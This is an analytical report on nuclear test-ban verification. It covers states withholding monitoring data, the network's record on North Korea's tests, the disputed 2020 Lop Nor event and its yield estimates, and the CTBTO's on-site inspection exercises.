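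The Nyonoksa explosion was strong enough for stations abroad to detect. An infrasound station at Bardufoss, in northern Norway, recorded it at nine in the morning Moscow time, according to NORSAR's *New data sheds further light on description of incidents reported in North-Russia*. NORSAR, the research institute that runs Norway's national data centre, also found a seismic signal, which meant the explosion had happened on the ground or in contact with something such as water. Bardufoss recorded a second, weaker signal about two hours later. NORSAR checked it against other stations in Norway and Finland but could not rule out that it came from a blast at a Finnish mine.

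Radioactivity data were harder to replace. Norway's station on Spitsbergen detected no radioactivity, but it was upwind of the accident and would not have detected a release. In the CTBTO's simulation, the plume first reached a station outside Russia on 18 August, in Ulaanbaatar, Mongolia. By then the plume would have been thinner, and two of the four isotopes found in Severodvinsk lose half their radioactivity in less than ten hours.

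National equipment filled part of this gap, since the list of isotopes came from the Russian weather service. But outsiders had to take that list on trust, because they had no recordings of their own to compare it with and the Russian government decided what to publish. If the wind blows the right way, most of the evidence from an accident in a large country can stay within its borders for days, and no arrangement of foreign stations can prevent that.

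### China's slow start

China agreed to host 11 stations and a laboratory. It had built most of the stations by the end of 2013, but had not connected any of them to the data centre in Vienna. Regular transmission began on 1 January 2014, according to the CTBTO's *Chinese monitoring stations now sending data* (2014).

In the South China Morning Post's *Beijing to share blast detection data with Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organisation*, an analyst who had worked for the CTBTO gave two reasons for the delay: China had "no legal obligation to provide data to anybody", and it was especially wary of sharing radionuclide data. This wariness reveals more about China's motives than the lack of a legal obligation, which only left it free to refuse. Foreign stations can often record the same earthquake as a Chinese seismometer, but an air filter may collect traces of an activity that nobody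 outside the country could detect.

The change came in August 2013, when Zerbo visited Beijing days after taking over the CTBTO and met the foreign minister and a deputy defence minister. North Korea had carried out its third nuclear test that February, and Chinese stations were well placed to help monitor it. Xu Guangyu, a researcher at the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, said the network could "constrain North Korea" and that a more active China could also press the United States to ratify the treaty.

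Both the practical reason and the bargaining reason fit the timing better than the law or the instruments, which had not changed. But Xu was explaining the decision from outside the government, and the arrival of a new CTBTO head who made China a priority may have mattered as much.

#### Certified, then silent

The Commission certified its first Chinese station, a radionuclide station in Lanzhou, in December 2016. Four more followed in 2017, according to the CTBTO: radionuclide stations in Guangzhou and Beijing, and primary seismic stations in Hailar and Lanzhou. In 2018 all five stopped sending data.

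A CTBTO spokeswoman said the testing phase had ended and the Commission was still negotiating contracts with the Chinese operators for work after certification. The two sides agreed in August 2019, and all five stations resumed transmission. In 2020, however, the US State Department accused China of "blocking the flow of data". Both accounts appear in Fox Business' *Possible Chinese nuclear testing stirs US concern*.

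The accounts are partly compatible. The missing contracts are a plausible cause, and they explain why every station stopped at the same stage of the process. But a government eager to share the data could probably have kept the stations running in the meantime. The State Department cited the interruption as one reason to suspect secret Chinese tests, but a months-long gap at seismic and radionuclide stations across the country is weak evidence of any particular test.

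The Commission did not certify another Chinese station for more than seven years. In 2025 it certified IS16, an infrasound station in Kunming that it had once expected to be installed in 2014. Robert Floyd, Zerbo's successor, visited China that October. According to the Global Times (2025), a Chinese state newspaper, China had started the certification process for two auxiliary seismic stations. By the end of the year, six of China's 11 stations were certified. The five uncertified stations were its four auxiliary seismic stations and a second infrasound station, in Beijing.

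Stations can take a long time even where the host is cooperating, so this delay may not all be due to political reluctance. The Russian station at Yuzhno-Sakhalinsk took 13 years, and the builders lost time to harsh winters and a dispute over a permit to clear trees. Before 2014, China had finished stations but did not connect them, which is much better evidence of reluctance than the slow certification since then.

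### Iran's disconnected stations

Iran once sent data and then stopped. The International Institute of Earthquake Engineering and Seismology, an Iranian research body, built a primary seismic station near the village of Charan, 45 kilometres northwest of Tehran. The Commission certified the station, as the CTBTO announced in *Six more IMS stations certified*. The Commission certifies a station only after receiving reliable data from it.

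In January 2018, however, the Iranian foreign ministry spokesman, Bahram Qasemi, said that the CTBTO had no active equipment in Iran and received no data from the country. He was responding to a report by the news site Al-Monitor, and called it incorrect. The report was about an export waiver from the Trump administration that allowed an American company to supply satellite and wireless equipment for Iran's stations. According to the Financial Tribune's *Iran's Nuclear Activities Not Being Monitored by CTBTO*, Al-Monitor listed stations in Tehran, Kerman and Shushtar and three more on the way.

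Qasemi said the CTBTO was not active in Iran because Iran had signed the treaty but not ratified it. This cannot be the whole reason, because the United States and China had not ratified it either and both hosted certified stations.

Some years earlier, Abolfazl Zohrehvand, an Iranian diplomat who took part in Iran's nuclear talks with the major powers, had given a more hostile explanation. He called the treaty "an espionage treaty" and the stations "dens of espionage", and suggested that Iran had halted plans to build more. According to Reuters, a new seismic station in neighbouring Turkmenistan had prompted the complaint. The CTBTO replied that negotiators, including Iran's, had chosen the site in the mid-1990s.

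Distrust of the organisation and of the states behind it, especially during a dispute over Iran's nuclear programme, explains Iran's position better than fear of exposure does. A seismometer near Tehran adds fairly little to what stations abroad can detect in Iran. Iran cannot switch off the station in Turkmenistan, and disconnecting its own stations mainly makes small events harder to detect.

Iran may also have lost out by holding back its data. When earthquakes shook northern Iran on 5 October 2024, people on social media claimed they were secret nuclear tests. The CTBTO analysed data from more than 25 stations. Floyd was still rejecting the claims in April 2026, and said the events were "entirely consistent with natural seismic events", according to Rudaw's *UN nuclear watchdog admits it can't catch every nuclear test*. Recordings from Iran's own stations could have given its government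 more evidence to publish against the claims.

### Non-signatories and the remaining gaps

India, Pakistan and North Korea are the only states known to have carried out nuclear explosions since the treaty opened for signature. The treaty's station list gives Pakistan a primary seismic station at Pari and an infrasound station at Rahimyar Khan, but the Commission has not been able to build either. India withdrew from the plan for the network in June 1996, and the list still gives the locations of four stations as "to be determined". North Korea has no stations on the list.

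The effect of a state withholding data depends on its neighbours. South Korea, Japan and China host primary seismic stations around North Korea, and the network detected all six of North Korea's announced tests. Coverage of South Asia is less secure. Iran, to the west of Pakistan, sent no data from its stations in 2018, and the stations in Bangladesh and Sri Lanka, on either side of India, needed help from the CTBTO in 2025 to keep running. A large explosion in India or Pakistan would still be obvious from far away. The lack of nearby stations matters for detecting a very small one, and for sampling any gas that leaks from it, which would first have to drift across a border.

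At the end of 2025, these were the 28 stations that still lacked certification, according to the CTBTO:

| Type | Installed, not certified | Under construction | Contract under negotiation | Not started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Auxiliary seismic | 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Infrasound | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Radionuclide | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 8 | 2 | 5 | 13 |

The CTBTO gives these totals by station type, not by country, but some of the hosts can be inferred. Pakistan's two stations and the four without a location must be among the 13 that nobody has started, so the two South Asian non-signatories account for almost half of them. China's four auxiliary stations probably make up more than half of the seven that are installed but not certified. Its infrasound station in Beijing is either under construction or not started. Some of the stations planned in Iran are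 probably in the last column.

The table understates the problem because Iran's station near Tehran is certified and so counts as finished even when it sends no data.

### Why these states held back

Russia, China and Iran could easily withhold data because they had no legal duty to send it and nobody could compel them. Officials or analysts cited the lack of a duty in all three cases. But every other host has the same freedom, and most send data nearly all the time, so the lack of a duty does not explain why these three governments wanted to refuse.

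Fear of exposure is most convincing as an explanation for why Russia withheld data in 2019 and China did so before 2014. In both cases the concern was greatest over radionuclide data, which can reveal what materials a country is handling. Russia's reported outages involved only radionuclide stations. A government that accepts seismometers may still object to the air filters used at these stations, even though both are remote sensors that don't require foreign inspectors to enter the country.

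Bargaining is harder to prove. Xu's remark about pressure on the United States supports the idea that China may have used its data as leverage, but the long contract negotiations could also have been ordinary disputes over money and responsibility. India and Pakistan objected to the treaty itself or to its timing, so a less revealing sensor would not have satisfied either country.

A radionuclide station could, in principle, be designed to report only the substances that distinguish a nuclear explosion from other sources, which might reduce the fear of exposure. But reactor accidents and nuclear explosions both involve fission and release many of the same isotopes, so a filter strict enough to protect Russia's missile programme might also discard evidence of a test.

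## What the sensors settled and what they could not: North Korea and Lop Nor

The monitoring network recorded all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. In June 2020 it also picked up a very weak signal from the region around Lop Nor, China's nuclear test site. In February 2026 the United States said the signal came from a secret nuclear explosion, but analysts still disagree about whether it came from an explosion.

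### Six declared tests

North Korea said on 3 October 2006 that it would carry out a nuclear test, and did so on 9 October. (The CTBTO's 2025 background document mistakenly gives 12 October.) Only about 60 percent of the network was working at the time, but 22 seismic stations recorded the shock, and signatories had an automatic estimate of its time, place and size in less than two hours, according to the CTBTO's *2006 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test*. Analysts' detailed results followed two days later.

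The network located the later tests more precisely:

| Test | Stations that recorded it | Area of the location estimate | Radioactive gas at the network's stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 22 | 880 km² | Yes, two weeks later |
| 25 May 2009 | 61 | 265 km² | None |
| 12 February 2013 | 96 | 181 km² | Yes, announced ten weeks later |
| 3 September 2017 | 189 | 109 km² | None mentioned |

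These figures come from the CTBTO's *2013 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2013) and its 2025 background document. The network also detected both 2016 tests.

The area is that of the ellipse in which analysts are confident the explosion took place. It shrank partly because the network had more stations and partly because the explosions were larger. The CTBTO measured the 2006 test at magnitude 4.08 and the 2017 test at 6.07. Each whole step in magnitude means waves ten times as large, so the waves from the 2017 test were about 100 times as large as those from 2006. Even the 2006 ellipse would have fitted within the 1,000 square kilometres that an inspection may cover.

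The CTBTO also detected more than 50 aftershocks of the 2017 test, the last in late 2023. Phelan (2026), in *North Korea’s Underground Nuclear Tests Are Reactivating Dormant Earthquake Fault Lines*, reports that scientists have counted 1,399 local earthquakes since North Korea began testing. The two counts cover different periods, but the gap between them suggests that many small events near a test site never appear in the network's results.

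North Korea was an easy case in one important way, because its government wanted the world to know about the tests and no one had to prove that they had happened against a denial. The network supplied the time, place and size of each explosion.

### Explosion or earthquake, chemical or nuclear

An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so it produces strong compressional waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock as they travel. An earthquake puts more of its energy into shear waves, which shake the rock from side to side. Seismologists compare the sizes of the two kinds of wave, and if the compressional waves are unusually strong, the event was probably an explosion.

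The comparison is less reliable for small events, which only a few nearby stations record clearly. Ringdal (1996) compared two small events from 1992 and 1995 and warned that nobody knew how much the ratio varied between events of the same type, so an unusual ratio might come from an explosion or a slightly odd earthquake.

Larger events near Lop Nor are easier to judge because seismologists can compare them with recordings of China's nuclear tests there. The ten documented tests between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes from 4.9 to 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026). *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) compared a magnitude 4.8 event near the site with earlier earthquakes in the region and with the nuclear tests, and found that its waves looked more like those of the earthquakes.

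Even a clear seismic reading cannot show that an explosion was nuclear. Only its radioactive products can confirm that, and noble gases such as xenon may be the only ones to escape from a well-contained underground test.

Two weeks after the 2006 test, a station at Yellowknife in Canada, 7,500 kilometres away, measured a raised level of xenon-133. Only ten of the 40 planned gas detection systems were running, all in test mode. Analysts used weather data to trace the air backwards and found that the gas was consistent with a release from North Korea. After the 2013 test, stations at Takasaki in Japan and Ussuriysk in Russia detected radioactive xenon. The CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* mentions no gas from the other four tests.

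The network therefore found direct evidence of a nuclear explosion in only two of the six cases. For the remaining four, other countries relied on North Korea's own announcements and on the size of the explosions. The 2017 test was far too large to be realistically explained by chemical explosives, but size cannot show whether an explosion of a few tonnes was nuclear or chemical.

Gas without a matching shock is also hard to interpret. A shock gives investigators a time and place to which they can trace the gas, and without one they have more trouble ruling out a reactor or a medical isotope factory as the source. The scientist De Geer proposed that radioactive traces pointed to two small North Korean tests in April and May 2010, although there was no seismic evidence of them. Schaff, Kim and Richards (2012) checked the claim against recordings from a seismic station in northeastern China.

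### The accusation against China

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He said China had also prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, and had used decoupling, setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity to weaken its seismic signal. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory.

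Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, described the evidence at the Hudson Institute. A seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nor, about 720 kilometres away. Yeaw said there was "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion", but would not estimate its yield or tell a reporter whether the United States had any other intelligence, according to *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026).

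The station is at Makanchi, near the Chinese border, and belongs to the international network. It is probably the one that the treaty's negotiators moved closer to China in 1996 to improve coverage of Lop Nor.

China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced less than four months earlier that the United States would resume testing, and DiNanno mentioned that announcement just before making the accusation. The timing is a reason to examine the claim carefully, but it does not show that the claim is false.

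On 6 February the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, said the network had not detected any event on 22 June 2020 consistent with a nuclear test. On 17 February he said it had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart", and gave approximate coordinates for both (CTBTO (2026)). The network can identify events consistent with nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. Both events were far below that level, so Floyd said it was impossible to establish their cause with confidence from these data alone.

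Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, a commentary for the Japan Institute of International Affairs, finds it unclear why the first statement left out the two events, and suggests that the American government and the secretariat may have been in contact before the second. The statements do not contradict each other, because the first said only that nothing looked like a nuclear test. But many readers would have taken the first one to mean that the network had recorded nothing.

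The 500-tonne figure is a threshold for identifying events. Stations can often record much weaker ones, but proving what caused them is harder. Liang cites a 2020 report by two specialists at an American weapons laboratory, who thought the network might detect explosions of a few tonnes near old test sites by comparing new signals with recordings of past explosions.

### What independent analysts found

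NORSAR, the Norwegian institute, found a small signal from the Lop Nor region at the time Yeaw had given. Its compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as expected from an explosion. But NORSAR warned that an earthquake can produce the same pattern, especially when only one good station has recorded it. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

NORSAR could not determine the location either. Seismologists can estimate an event's distance from one station by measuring how long after the compressional waves the slower shear waves arrive. They can also estimate its direction if the station has several sensors. But at 720 kilometres, an error of five degrees in direction moves the estimated location by about 60 kilometres. The two events were about 59 kilometres apart according to the CTBTO's coordinates, and Osugi calculates that both were well over 100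 kilometres from the test site. The United States places the event at the site.

#### A search for missed events

Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, looked for events the Vienna data centre might have missed. The centre usually looks for a sudden rise in ground movement above the background noise. Kitov instead had a computer search the data for signals with the same shape as recordings of 76 known events in the region. This can reveal a signal too weak to stand out from the noise.

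The search covered 21 to 23 June and found 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June. The centre's bulletin listed only one event in the area over those days. Kitov also examined more than 5,000 events recorded by the centre in the wider region since 2003, and concluded that the centre's catalogue is complete only down to about magnitude 4.

Twenty of the 30 events happened between 06:00 and 15:00, and Kitov thinks most came from mining and other industry. If those times are in Coordinated Universal Time, as seems likely, they are 2 p.m. to 11 p.m. Beijing time, which fits a working day only loosely. No analyst has checked the 30 events, and Kitov does not say whether any matches the American claim.

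The study shows that small events are common in the region, so one more weak signal is not suspicious in itself. The study is a weaker test of whether China carried out a nuclear explosion, because its 76 model events all date from 2003 or later, after China's last declared test in 1996. The search was therefore best suited to finding repeats of earthquakes and industrial blasts.

#### Satellite images

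*Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* compares commercial images of the northern tunnels at Lop Nor from 26 March and 25 June 2020. Rodgers and Bermudez, who wrote it for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, saw no significant activity or changes. They could not rule out a test elsewhere on the large site, or one that left no visible trace.

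They also found that the US Geological Survey had recorded a magnitude 4.1 event on 22 June, roughly 200 kilometres from the test site. It happened in the same minute as the single event in the Vienna bulletin, so the two are almost certainly the same. It came 80 minutes after the disputed signal and was much stronger. Neither Kitov nor the CSIS authors think it was a test.

#### The case for an explosion

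*China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, published in August 2026 by the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), is the analysis most favourable to the American claim. It calls the evidence inconclusive but takes the accusation seriously. It argues that the double signal matches neither an earthquake nor a typical mining blast, and that the second event may have been the collapse of a cavity left by an explosion.

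A collapse could explain why Yeaw describes a single explosion when the CTBTO recorded two events. But the collapse would have to be in the same place as the explosion, and the CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are 59 kilometres apart. The coordinates may well be wrong by that much, but then they are also too uncertain to show that either event happened at the test site, as SWP says.

SWP also points to new tunnels, roads and explosives stores at Lop Nor between 2020 and 2024. These are consistent with preparations for nuclear tests, but SWP notes that similar work is visible at the American and Russian sites. All three countries may carry out lawful subcritical experiments underground, so construction alone cannot show that China has done anything more.

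### From magnitude to yield

To estimate the size of an explosion from its seismic waves, seismologists use formulas based on tests of known yield. In 1992 Frode Ringdal, Peter Marshall and Ralph Alewine published one for Soviet tests in hard rock at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan:

mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

Here mb is the magnitude measured from waves that travel through the Earth's interior, and Y is the yield in kilotons. Putting in the American figure of 2.75 gives:

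log₁₀ Y = (2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75 = −2.27, so Y = 0.0054 kilotons, or about 5 tonnes

This assumes that the explosion was fully coupled, meaning that the explosive was packed tightly against the rock. If the explosion took place in a cavity, the true yield could be much larger:

| Setting | Reduction in apparent yield | Possible true yield |
|---|---|---|
| Packed against rock | None | About 5 tonnes |
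| Long, tunnel-shaped cavity | 5 to 10 times | 27 to 54 tonnes |
| Cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 times | 110 to 220 tonnes |
| Cavity in salt, the best result on record | 70 times | About 380 tonnes |

The factors for tunnels come from chemical explosions that Kitov cites. Those for rock and salt come from a 2012 report by the US National Academies, which Liang describes.

None of these yields is precise. An error of 0.3 in the magnitude could put the fully coupled estimate anywhere from 2 to 14 tonnes, which is close to NORSAR's own range of 3 to 15. The formula is also based on much larger explosions, and the rock at Lop Nor may carry waves differently from the rock at Semipalatinsk. Yields are uncertain even for very large explosions. The CTBTO measured North Korea's 2017 test at magnitude 6.07 and the US Geological Survey put it at 6.3, which the formula converts to 145 kilotons and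 about 290 kilotons.

By the same formula, a fully coupled explosion of 500 tonnes has a magnitude of 4.2. A decoupled explosion of the same size in hard rock would produce a seismic signal like that of a coupled explosion of 12 to 25 tonnes, well below the network's identification threshold. The threshold therefore applies only if the tester has not tried to hide the explosion.

#### Salt or granite

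Salt allows the greatest decoupling. Rodgers and Bermudez think Lop Nor is well suited to decoupling because the site lies in a salt lake, but Liang notes that China carried out its known tests there in granite and other rock. A salt lake at the surface does not guarantee a thick layer of salt underground. The decoupling factor of 20 to 40 is therefore the better guide unless someone shows that China dug a cavity in salt.

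Decoupling also requires a lot of digging. Kitov estimates that a cavity about 20 metres in radius could hide a one-kiloton explosion. The necessary volume grows roughly in proportion to the yield, so an explosion of 200 to 400 tonnes would need a cavity 12 to 15 metres in radius, which means removing about 7,000 to 13,000 cubic metres of rock. Workers could do this years in advance, so two satellite images taken three months apart might well miss the digging.

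Even if a nuclear test's seismic waves are hidden, radioactive gas can still leak out. Kitov notes that this vapour can always escape through cracks in hard rock, and that only thick, impermeable salt would contain it reliably. Osugi points out that nobody has announced finding radioactive material from the 2020 event. That counts slightly against the American claim, but the sensors also found no gas from several of North Korea's much larger tests.

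#### A chemical explosion

If the signal came from an explosion, the explosion could still have been chemical. SWP starts from an American estimate of 10 tonnes for a fully coupled explosion and multiplies it by 20 to 40 to account for decoupling. It concludes that an explosion of 200 to 400 tonnes would be unusually large for a lawful experiment, and so would probably be nuclear.

This reasoning is partly circular. The yield is large only if China dug a cavity to hide the explosion, and the main reason to think it did so is the suspicion that the explosion was nuclear. Without the cavity, the same signal fits about 5 to 10 tonnes of ordinary explosive, which a construction crew or a weapons laboratory might use. Osugi suggests that advance notice of blasts above 300 tonnes could have prevented the suspicion, but a blast this small would have fallen below that threshold.

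On 30 September 2026, the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect* (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the explosion took place in a tunnel and imitated a decoupled nuclear test of the kind the United States accuses China of conducting. Such experiments may help analysts read weak signals, but from far away they could also look like the tests they imitate.

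The size of the explosion affects how much China could have gained from it. According to the National Academies report, nuclear tests below 100 tonnes could help with weapon safety and simple low-yield designs, while tests between 100 tonnes and one kiloton could help improve more advanced designs. Estimates for Lop Nor range from below 100 tonnes to above it. The seismic data therefore leave open both whether China broke the ban and how much a violation would matter.

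### What inspectors could have found

If the treaty had been in force in 2020, the United States could have asked for an inspection, and a team could have started its search nine days after the request. By then the most useful evidence would have been fading. Xenon-133 loses half its radioactivity about every five days, so about 30 percent would remain after nine days and 2 percent after a month. Aftershocks from such a small event would be weak and might stop quickly.

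Argon-37 lasts longer. It forms when neutrons from a nuclear explosion strike calcium in the surrounding rock. Its half-life is 35 days, so more than half would remain after a month. But in 2025 the CTBTO was still working on gaps in its ability to measure argon-37, carry out seismic surveys and drill during an inspection, so a team sent in 2020 might not have been ready to use these methods fully.

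North Korea's 2013 test shows why a search on the ground can be worthwhile when distant sensors find no gas. A month after the explosion, no station had detected gas from it, but the CTBTO said at the time that an inspection could still have found evidence.

Inspectors at Lop Nor could have measured gas in the soil, looked for heaps of excavated rock and, after the first 25 days, used instruments to search for a cavity. To prove that the explosion was nuclear, they would have needed to find either gases that a nuclear explosion produces or radioactive rock. The rock would stay radioactive for decades, so drilling might still find it today, but the drillers would have to know almost exactly where to look.

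Finding the right place to inspect would have been difficult. An inspection area can be no more than 50 kilometres across, so one area could not have contained both of the CTBTO's locations, let alone the test site. The United States would presumably have chosen the tunnels it suspected. China could then have pointed out that the treaty's network placed the events more than 100 kilometres away. It could also have declared some buildings and tunnels sensitive and kept inspectors out of them.

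Because of these limits, an inspection would have been more likely to prove a violation than to disprove one. Radioactive debris of the right age would have been proof. Finding nothing would have weakened the accusation, but the United States could have replied that the team searched the wrong place or arrived too late.

### Would 30 members have voted for it?

The Executive Council does not exist, so nobody can know how it would have voted, but the regional allocation of its seats gives a rough idea. If every member from North America, Western Europe and Eastern Europe except Russia supported an inspection, about half of the 30 votes needed would still have to come from Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, which have 34 seats between them. A few governments there, such as Japan and Australia, might be easy to persuade.

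On the public evidence, the other votes look doubtful. The case rests on a weak signal that NORSAR could not identify and that the CTBTO located far from the test site. The request would have to include all the data behind the suspicion, so Washington would have to either reveal any secret intelligence or leave it out. Governments that depend on China for trade could also abstain, which has the same effect as voting no.

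However, Council members could vote for an inspection without condemning China. Some might want to settle the dispute, and China might even prefer an inspection to years of accusations. The politics would also have been different, since the treaty could have been in force only if both the United States and China had ratified it. Still, the Council seems unlikely to have approved an inspection in 2020 unless the United States had shown it more evidence than it has shown the public.

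Timing would have been another obstacle. The United States did not publicly accuse China of this test until more than five and a half years later. If American analysts needed even a few months to become confident, the short-lived gases would have disappeared before the Council met. An inspection system helps most when the sensors quickly produce a strong reason for suspicion, and less when events are so weak that analysts need years to interpret them.

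### Monitoring without a way to investigate

The network helped in the Lop Nor dispute but could not settle it. The United States could cite a recording from an international system, and scientists in Norway and elsewhere could check the claim.

But without inspections, the accuser never has to submit its case for formal review. The United States can say it is nearly certain, decline to say what else it knows, and cite the alleged test in a debate about resuming its own testing. To request an inspection under the treaty, it would have had to present its evidence to a council, which could penalise a frivolous or abusive request.

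The accused state also loses a way to defend itself. SWP argues that if China does not respond openly, there will be strong grounds to conclude that it carried out a test. This is too harsh, because an innocent government with other secrets at the site would also have good reason to stay silent. Managed access could have let an innocent China offer some evidence while protecting those secrets. Until the treaty enters into force, China can do so only by inviting visitors.

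The lack of inspections may also make cheating more attractive. A government planning a small decoupled test has to worry about leaks, satellites and foreign intelligence, but not about a team arriving with drills and gas detectors. Even a small chance of an inspection would add some risk, and the government would have to hide the cavity and the debris as well as the seismic signal. The strength of this deterrent is uncertain because nobody has been able to observe how states behave under a test ban with working inspections.

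## Inspections rehearsed but never used: Kazakhstan, Jordan, Namibia

The Preparatory Commission could not have sent inspectors to Lop Nor, but it already has most of what they would need. Its inspection division has permanent staff in Vienna, a stock of equipment, a draft operational manual and about 240 trained "surrogate inspectors" nominated by governments. They are called surrogates because states can appoint real inspectors only after the treaty enters into force, and until then the division may only practise.

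The division works in a cycle set out in a 2006 strategic plan, according to CTBTO's *On-Site Inspection Exercises*. Staff develop a method and try it on a small scale, train the surrogates, and then run larger and larger exercises. Independent evaluators observe the exercises and interview and survey the participants, and their findings shape the next round.

Most exercises practise one part of an inspection. In 2007 a team measured radiation near Chernobyl and set up a field laboratory for the first time. In 2012 staff in Vienna spent five days practising the steps between receiving a request and sending the team. Only the exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008, Jordan in 2014 and Namibia in 2026 have combined the parts on a large scale.

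### Kazakhstan and Jordan

The 2008 exercise took place in September at Semipalatinsk, the former Soviet test site, where the CTBTO had already held smaller trials in 1999, 2002 and 2005. The organisation describes it as the first to test all aspects of an inspection comprehensively, but it tested the stages of an inspection more fully than the instruments. Summers and Bramnik's *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise in 2026 (IFE26)* lists 17 activities and techniques that the treaty allows, and reports that the team in Kazakhstan made full use of only four: position finding, visual observation, still photography and seismometers that detect aftershocks. Although visual observation was one of the four, the division had not yet developed a method for visual searches on the ground. Governments had lent the gamma-ray detectors, which did not meet the Commission's specifications.

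The exercise in Jordan was much bigger. It lasted six weeks, involved more than 200 people in Jordan and Vienna, and needed about 150 tonnes of equipment. The inspectors had to search a defined area for traces of a fictional but technically realistic scenario. They made full use of eight techniques, twice as many as in Kazakhstan, and had 50 seismic stations instead of 30. Spread evenly over the largest area the treaty allows, 30 stations would be almost six kilometres apart and 50 about four and a half. The closer spacing matters because a small explosion produces only weak aftershocks.

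Summers and Bramnik, who both work in the inspection division, compare the three exercises technique by technique. These are some of the entries:

| Technique | Kazakhstan 2008 | Jordan 2014 | Plan for Namibia 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording aftershocks | Full, 30 stations | Full, 50 stations | Available, with data sent by radio or similar link |
| Gamma-ray measurement | Limited | Full, with governments' help | Available |
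| Radioactive xenon | Not used | Full or partial, with governments' help | Available |
| Argon-37 | Demonstration only | Full or partial, with governments' help | Analysis away from the site only |
| Ground-penetrating radar | Limited | Full | Available |
| Gravity mapping | Not used | Full | Available |
| Sending seismic waves through the ground | Not used | Partial, with governments' help | Available, with a hired source |
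| Resonance seismometry | Not used | Not used | Partial, no data processing |
| Drilling | Not used | Not used | Concept only |

The division expected to have 14 of the 17 techniques fully available for Namibia. That is progress, although having an instrument available is a lower standard than using it successfully. In Jordan, six techniques had depended on help from individual governments. A government can easily promise help for an exercise it has known about for years, but it might hesitate if the team were going to inspect an ally or an important trading partner. The division is therefore better prepared when it owns or hires the equipment itself.

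Open Nuclear Network's *Federica Petrucci Co-Authored a CTBTO Research Fellowship Paper* describes a comparison of the Kazakhstan and Jordan exercises that recommends better logistics, better data integration and more regional training. The search depends on data integration because one team may find a faint aftershock, another disturbed soil and a third a trace of gas, and somebody has to notice that all three point to the same valley. The CTBTO tested an early version of a mapping system for this purpose in 2017 and tested the system again in 2023.

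### Namibia

The CTBTO originally planned its next large exercise for 2025 and, according to New Era's *Floyd reappointed as CTBTO executive secretary*, expected to hold it in Sri Lanka. Sri Lanka then withdrew, and Namibia confirmed in November 2025 that it would host instead. The change of country and date stretched the gap since the Jordan exercise to 12 years, long enough for many of the people who gained experience there to have moved on. One aim of the new exercise was to check that the division could still do what it had done in 2014.

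The exercise was due to run from 10 October to 20 November 2026. Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's head, described it in an interview with the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026). About 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part, including Russians. One group played the inspectors, another the inspected state, and others the states that had requested the inspection.

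An outside task force wrote the scenario, and experts placed physical evidence in the desert for the inspectors to find. The exercise used no nuclear material or explosives, so the organisers supplied artificial data in place of some of the traces a real test would leave. They could also introduce events to hurry the team, disrupt its work or steer it towards something they wanted to test.

The inspectors had about 900 square kilometres to search (Hartman 2026, *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*). A real team would have at most 40 people and might start work on the fifth day after approval, with its first report due on the 25th. To search the whole area by then, it would have to cover 45 square kilometres a day. No team could do this thoroughly on foot, so it has to use flights, aftershock monitoring and radiation surveys to rule out most of the area quickly, then concentrate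 on a few places.

The area stretched from the Khan River to the Rössing mine and included dry riverbeds, rocky ground and soil naturally rich in uranium, according to Namib Times' *Nuclear Monitoring Exercise Puts Erongo in Global Spotlight* (2026). The soil makes the search harder because uranium and its decay products emit gamma rays whether or not anyone has set off a bomb. A high reading is therefore weak evidence of a nuclear test until inspectors identify the substances that caused it.

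The logistics of the exercise were much easier than those of a real inspection. The CTBTO moved about 150 tonnes of equipment to Namibia by sea and air, and arranged aircraft, accommodation and communications with the government months ahead. A real team would have to reach the country within six days of the request, which rules out sea freight for almost any destination. The CTBTO has practised launching an inspection separately, but only in Vienna, without delivering the equipment to a distant site.

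By early December 2026 the CTBTO had not published an evaluation of the exercise, so it is too soon to say how well the newer techniques worked.

### What is still missing

One technical gap is that the division can have argon-37 analysed in a laboratory elsewhere but was still developing a way to measure it in the field. Samples must stay in the country if the team can analyse them there. Without a field instrument, the inspectors would have a good case for sending samples abroad, but a host that wanted to delay them could dispute it while the gas decayed.

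Suitable sensors existed for resonance seismometry, which looks for cavities by how the ground above them vibrates, but there was no way to process the data. Drilling is further behind. The exercises in Kazakhstan and Jordan did not include it, and the division had only a concept for Namibia. Yet once the gases have gone, radioactive rock recovered by drilling may be the only conclusive evidence left. Exercise organisers have little reason to hire a drilling rig for a site with no explosion chamber underneath, so drilling could remain untried for longer than the other methods. More money and engineering could fill all three gaps.

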